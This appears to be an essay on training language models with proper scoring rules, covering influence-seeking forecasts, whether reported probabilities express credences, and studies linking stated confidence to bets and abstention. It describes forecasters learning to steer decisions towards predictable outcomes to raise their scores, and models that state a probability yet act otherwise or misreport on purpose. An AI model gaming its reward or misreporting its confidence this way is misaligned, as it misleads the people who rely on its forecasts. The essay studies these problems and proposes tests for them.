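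Hudson proposes having several forecasters compete, with each one's reward equal to its score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains no advantage by making the event more predictable, because that helps its rivals equally. GRPO compares answers within a group in a similar way. Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that advised a simulated decision-maker on eight possible actions. With ordinary scoring, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, because the networks learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. With competitive scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

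Chan suggests paying human experts a fixed salary and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. It is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. An auditor would also need an independent estimate of the true probability.

### Tests on language models

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes telling a language model that researchers will try to do whatever it says, then asking it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model favoured simple experiments, but did so less when told that the researchers would ignore its answer, it might be choosing outcomes that are easy to predict.

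No published study appears to have run this or a similar test on a language model trained with a proper scoring rule. The evidence for influence-seeking forecasts therefore comes from mathematics and small simulations.

The worked example could serve as a more precise test. Researchers could tell a trained forecaster that a report of q will set the event's probability to 0.2 + 0.6q, then compare its answer with its forecast for an event whose probability is fixed at 0.5. A model that answers 0.5 for the fixed event but 0 or 1 for the other would be using its influence to improve its score. An answer of 0.5 to both would be less informative, because the model might have just solved the equation as a maths problem. Researchers would also need realistic cases in which the model has to infer that people will act on its forecast.

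## Whether a trained probability report expresses a credence

On questions with a fixed outcome, a model that reports how strongly it expects that outcome can write exactly the same numbers as a model that has only learned which number scores best. The first model's number expresses a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, while the second's is only calibrated reporting. Proper scoring rules can't settle which kind of model wrote a number, because their inventors designed them for people and assumed that the forecaster had a credence.

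### Eliciting a credence and training a report

Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities assumes that a person already has a probability in mind and wants a high score. Savage built on the work of Bruno de Finetti, who used a squared penalty to define a personal probability as the number a person would choose when facing that penalty. In both cases, the person holds the probability and wants a good score.

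Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe paying people according to their Brier scores. They point out that a language model can't receive the money, and that it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that said the answer would be graded by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, announcing the score changed the probabilities about as little as repeating the ordinary prompt did. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed considerably more. A stable answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have been honest from the start or the promised score may have given it no incentive to be honest.

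Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters so that high-scoring reports become more common. The formula for the expected penalty is the same as for a human forecaster, but the probability in it is now the frequency of an outcome in the training data, and the training algorithm does the averaging. The model doesn't have to represent that probability in any form, or expect or want the reward.

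Suppose a model gets 60% of questions about dates right and 90% of all others. The reward depends only on what the model writes, so a habit of writing "0.6" after a date and "0.9" after anything else earns the same expected reward as a careful self-assessment that produces the same two numbers.

This doesn't show that a trained model lacks credences. Herrmann and Levinstein reject any inference from what a system's training optimises to how the system achieves it. They note that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Forming an estimate may be the most effective way to score well on thousands of varied questions, in which case training would favour it. A crude habit like the one about dates would score worse than a method that could also distinguish a well-remembered date from a half-remembered one.

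### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve good calibration while knowing nothing about the events, so good calibration doesn't by itself show that a forecaster believes its forecasts. Their result covers any sequence of yes/no outcomes, including one that an opponent picks to make the forecasts poorly calibrated. The forecaster only has to see each outcome after forecasting it and make some of the forecasts at random.

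Randomness matters because an opponent who can predict the forecast can always defeat it. This happened in the Covid example, where infections spread exactly when the forecast was 0.5 or less. If the forecaster draws its number at random after the opponent has chosen, the opponent can't do this.

A simple method with this guarantee divides the probability scale into ten ranges, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. The forecaster picks a range that is still unused, or one where events have followed its forecasts about as often as the range implies. If there is no such range, then events have happened too often or too rarely in every range. They can't happen too rarely for the lowest range or too often for the highest, so there must be two neighbouring ranges where events happened too often for the lower one and too rarely for the upper one.

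Suppose these are 0.3–0.4 and 0.4–0.5. Compared with a frequency of 0.4, the lower range has had 6 events too many and the upper range 3 too few. The forecaster picks the lower range with probability 1/3 and the upper range with probability 2/3. If the event happens, it adds 0.6 to the lower range's excess or takes 0.6 off the upper range's shortfall, depending on which range the forecaster picked. Weighting each change by its probability and by the size of the error it alters gives

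1/3 × 6 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.

If the event doesn't happen, the changes are 0.4 with the signs reversed, and also cancel. So each forecast adds at most 1 on average to the sum of the squared errors, whatever the opponent does. After T forecasts, the ten errors add up to at most √(10T) on average. That is about 3% of the forecasts after 10,000 and 0.3% after a million.

This forecaster would follow the same steps whether it was predicting rain, elections or coin tosses, so calibration alone can't establish that a forecaster believes anything. A forecaster that announces the base rate every day is a similar example, but it at least has to know the base rate.

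The theorem doesn't account for the results of trained language models. A model with fixed parameters receives no feedback on the outcomes of its test questions, so it can't correct itself as this method does. The method also doesn't guarantee resolution, because it can't distinguish wet days from dry ones in advance. A model whose probabilities separate likely events from unlikely ones must have some information about them.

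Something can contain information without believing it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow. Someone can learn from the tracks which animals passed by, but the snow has no beliefs about animals.

### What else a credence requires

Frank Ramsey linked credence to betting in 1926. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 will pay up to about 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. On this account, a model that states 0.7 has the matching credence only if it would buy the ticket at 60 cents and refuse it at 80. RLCR and the forecasting rewards never train such choices, so any match between the model's stated probabilities and its bets would need another source.

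The betting account is awkward to apply to typed decision models. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes one such model, Laya, whose training reward combines several strictly proper scoring rules. When offered a bet, Laya returns a distribution over the options, and other software makes the choice. Whether Laya has betting dispositions depends on whether that software counts as part of the forecaster.

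Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system based on its behaviour as a whole. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes a version of this view from Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, the system's training history is irrelevant. A stated probability is one action among many, and it expresses a credence to the extent that the same degree of belief would also predict the system's other actions.

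A third tradition takes credences to be real internal states that cause behaviour. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models usually mean literally that the models have such states. They also argue that these credences plausibly exist, although the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods of measuring them may fail even if they do exist.

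Keeling and Street argue for a literal reading because researchers say they want honest models, and honesty requires more than calibrated numbers. They quote an earlier observation that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". A proper scoring rule would fully reward that imitation.

One argument that language models have credences is an inference to the best explanation. Credences might explain why models can navigate a simulated room, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, but the activations might reflect something other than belief, or something that doesn't come in degrees. Models trained with proper scoring rules provide new evidence, because they report graded numbers that follow the chance of being right. A graded internal signal is a natural explanation for this, and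 the experiments that swapped Gemma's hidden states show that such a signal can drive a stated confidence. This makes the case for credences somewhat stronger than it was in 2024.

Keeling and Street's first doubt about measuring credences is that a model samples its stated confidence, so it could have written a different number. Counting answers over many samples doesn't obviously help, because the counts depend on the temperature and sampling method the user selects. Training with a Brier penalty weakens this objection, since the best policy writes one number almost every time. But the policy would do so whether or not that number expressed a credence.

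Herrmann and Levinstein also look inside the model and propose four conditions for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representation should be right about things the model is in a position to know, obey logic and probability, work the same way across subjects, and help determine what the model does. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees.

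Scoring rules reward accuracy directly, and most of the trained models learned to separate right from wrong answers on familiar questions. The rules do less to encourage coherence, because they score each report separately. In principle, rewarding accuracy should also produce coherence. Hofweber and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by James Joyce that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative with a better Brier score, whatever happens. For example, credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a total penalty of 0.61 if it rains and 0.41 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.45 and 0.55 lower these totals to 0.605 and 0.405. But a gain of 0.005 is tiny compared with the noise in single outcomes, which may be why OpenForecaster improved its scores even as its forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent.

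Uniformity also looks weak. Training on news questions didn't improve yes/no forecasts, and a probe fitted to trivia answers gave estimates that were far too low on mathematics. The reward doesn't measure use, the condition that most clearly separates a credence from a reporting habit.

### Defining credence by the probability of "yes"

Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition that applies to any proposition. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could say yes, then do the same for no. The credence in p is

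probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent).

If the model assents with probability 0.42, dissents with probability 0.18 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.42/0.60, or 0.7.

They don't think every model has beliefs that this number could measure. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a pretrained model's internal states function properly if they help predict text, true or not. They think fine-tuning for truthfulness can change that by selecting internal states because they contribute to true answers. They worry that human feedback rewards what raters believe is true. Rewards based on checked answers or real outcomes avoid this problem, so the training methods discussed here should be among the best candidates for producing beliefs.

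Reinforcement learning can also make the proposed measure invalid. Suppose that p has a 0.7 chance of being true, given all the information available to the model. The probability of "yes" that scores best then depends on how the developer trains the answer.

| Training for the answer to "Is it the case that p?" | Best probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Log loss on the true answer | 0.7 |
| c − p reward | 0.7 |
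| 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | 1 |
| The same, but −3 for a wrong "yes" | 0 |

In the last row, "yes" earns −0.2 on average and "no" earns 0.3. The model has the same evidence in all four cases, but the definition assigns it credences ranging from certainty that p is true to certainty that p is false. A plain reward for being right is about as pure a case of training for truth as there is, and on this account it gives the model beliefs but makes the model appear certain of all of them.

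Measuring assent before reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, because Hofweber and colleagues deny that the model has beliefs at that stage. The assent definition works better for models trained with log loss or c − p on true answers, where the probability of "yes" is itself the forecast. The ratio that Fan and colleagues read from two special tokens has the same form as the assent formula, and it too makes sense as a forecast only because it was trained with a squared loss.

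RLCR pushes the sampling probability of the preferred answer towards 1 while training the model to write, say, 0.7 beside it. Hofweber and colleagues leave expressions of certainty out of the definition, but suggest that a rational speaker's expressions should match its credences. By that standard the RLCR model is irrational, even though it is doing what it is rewarded for. It seems more sensible to conclude that "yes" has become an action and that the written number is the better candidate for a credence.

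Keeling and Street reject the same formula for other reasons. It ignores replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to p, and its result changes with the wording of the question. Including more replies and averaging over wordings might reduce these problems, but would not undo the effect of the reward. Hofweber and colleagues themselves limit the definition to "revealed belief" and say it fails for models that can lie.

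They also describe a strong belief as one that is hard to give up given new evidence, which suggests a test. If a model outputs "yes" with probability 0.99 after training with a 0/1 reward, but switches to "no" when it is given one mildly unfavourable article, the 0.99 did not measure the strength of a belief.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Several studies have compared stated probabilities with choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write Python functions. A correct submission earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The contracts came in 512 sequences of nine, and the model could solve half of the tasks. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

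All the models were overconfident, but they nearly always accepted when the stated chance was above a certain threshold and declined when it was below. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the stated chances. However, the model wrote the chance and then the decision in the same reply, so it could have made the decision agree with the number it had just written. A threshold also fits easily when a model accepts almost everything.

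Part of their evidence for rationality is empty. They let the threshold vary with the model's winnings w, worked out how much the model must value each level of winnings, and checked that it always valued more money over less. Their equation for a threshold t and a value function u rearranges to

t[u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − t)[u(w) − u(w − 1)].

The models could not have failed this check, because for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, if one extra dollar has positive value, then so does every other.

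After several contracts with feedback, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, but its stated chances of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. The difference could also mean that past failures influenced its decisions in a way its stated probabilities didn't reflect.

Yamin and colleagues avoided the copying problem by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. They used 200 cases from each of four diagnostic tasks, and the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains all the information behind the model's decision, also knowing the decision shouldn't help anyone predict who is ill. Suppose a model states 0.3 for 100 patients and diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If 10 of those 20 are ill and only 20 of the other 80 are, the decisions contain information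 missing from the stated probability, even though 0.3 is calibrated.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help, but most of the failures were small. Adding the decision reduced the squared error in predicting illness by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices also moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, and only one combination clearly violated that pattern.

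A model can fail the test even when its report and its decision come from the same credence. For example, it might round a credence of 0.34 to 0.3 in its report but use 0.34 in its decision. Fan and colleagues found that trained models report very few distinct numbers, so rounding could matter a good deal. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting on purpose, as Yamin and colleagues note.

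Smolin and Wilder allow for such noise by treating the credence as a hidden quantity that every response reflects imperfectly. They tested nine models on 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social-science experiment will have the higher average. For each case they collected three probability judgements and 13 decisions, each from a different prompt. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

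Some of the decisions came in matched sets. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above a third, another offered a bet that gained 2 points or lost 1, and another penalised a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm. Anyone who maximises expected value should use the same probability threshold in all three.

For the most capable models, the inferred number ordered pairs of responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability retained more than 90% of the predictive advantage over guessing that all the other responses provided together. If those responses ordered 90% of pairs correctly, for example, the stated probability alone would order more than 86% correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra also came closest to acting at the instructed thresholds, while weaker models often required a higher probability when the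 choice was framed as a bet.

This is the best evidence that stated probabilities can fit a wider pattern of choice, and an interpretationist could reasonably call that pattern a credence. Someone who thinks a credence must be an internal cause could still doubt this, because sixteen separate habits would also agree if each responded to the same obvious features of a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. But when Smolin and Wilder fitted the method on two areas and applied it to the third, with a type of prompt it hadn't seen, predictions for the best models stayed accurate, and separate habits would have to be remarkably well matched to produce that result.

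Their results also make it less clear whose credence a reported probability expresses. They sampled several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then several probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A credence that depends this much on the preceding text belongs partly to a particular conversation, and the same model can give different probabilities for the same case in two conversations.

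Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded two kinds of confidence: the rescaled sampling probability of the chosen option and a rating the model stated in a separate step. Then they asked the questions again with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question.

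Both kinds of confidence predicted abstention in all four models, and each improved the prediction made from the other alone. The stated rating did this even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is evidence against the idea that stated confidence is always unconnected to the model's other behavior, because the rating was not part of the model's input when it chose whether to abstain.

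Abstentions matched the instructed thresholds much less closely. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even when its measured confidence was 80%. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that worked best.

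They also shifted Gemma's activations along a "confidence" direction, which changed its abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they found the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which it only slightly preferred answering. Moving along that direction should therefore change abstention even if the direction has nothing to do with confidence in the answer. A better test would derive the direction from questions with no option to abstain.

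The link between a model's reported probabilities and its tool use remains largely untested. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models, after every tool call in long software tasks, to estimate their chance of success. They analysed how accurate the estimates were, but not whether a model did more checking when its estimate was low.

### Isolated reports and trained human forecasters

The case against treating stated probabilities as credences is strongest for models trained with proper scoring rule rewards. The studies of bets and abstention used general models, none of them known to have had this training. Those models' stated probabilities may fit their decisions because the same broad training produced both. A reward that applies only to the stated number could change it without changing the decisions. Guo and colleagues' Llama model, for example, learned to state much lower confidence,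 and its output changed most at the confidence digit. The reward did not require its other choices to become more cautious.

A model trained with a proper scoring rule could write "0.3" beside a line of code as the probability that it will work, and then run the code as if it were certain to work. Better calibration would make this more misleading to anyone who used the number to predict what the model will do.

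One argument that a trained report can still express a credence is that people also learn to forecast from scores. Weather forecasters and tournament players adjust how they forecast after seeing their scores, and nobody concludes that they have stopped believing what they say. Part of what they learn is how to use the scale, for instance to say 75% when they have the feeling they used to call 90%. The Qwen study found that a model similarly learned to convert an internal signal into a probability. If learning the scale from outcomes meant that a report didn't express a credence, the reports of the best human forecasters wouldn't express credences either.

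The comparison is imperfect because the human forecaster had beliefs and acted on them before being scored. Someone who learns to give rain a 70% chance instead of 90% will usually also become more willing to go out without an umbrella. But this difference is in how the person uses the estimate, and people can also fail to act on the estimates they report. An analyst who has learned to write "60%" in reports to keep a good score, but invests as if the event were certain, doesn't have a credence of 0.6 either. Being trained by a score is compatible with having a credence, for both people and models, and how the number affects their other behaviour is better evidence of a credence than where the number came from.

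Researchers could check this by offering a model the same bets before and after calibration training. In a fresh conversation, the model would see one of its own answers and choose whether to accept a bet that wins $1 if the answer is right and loses $1 if it is wrong. Guo and colleagues' model was right about 36% of the time after training. If training had changed its credences, and it used to accept most of these bets, it should now decline most of them, including those on answers to which it gives low probabilities. If it still accepted them all, training would have changed the reported probabilities but not whatever determines its bets.
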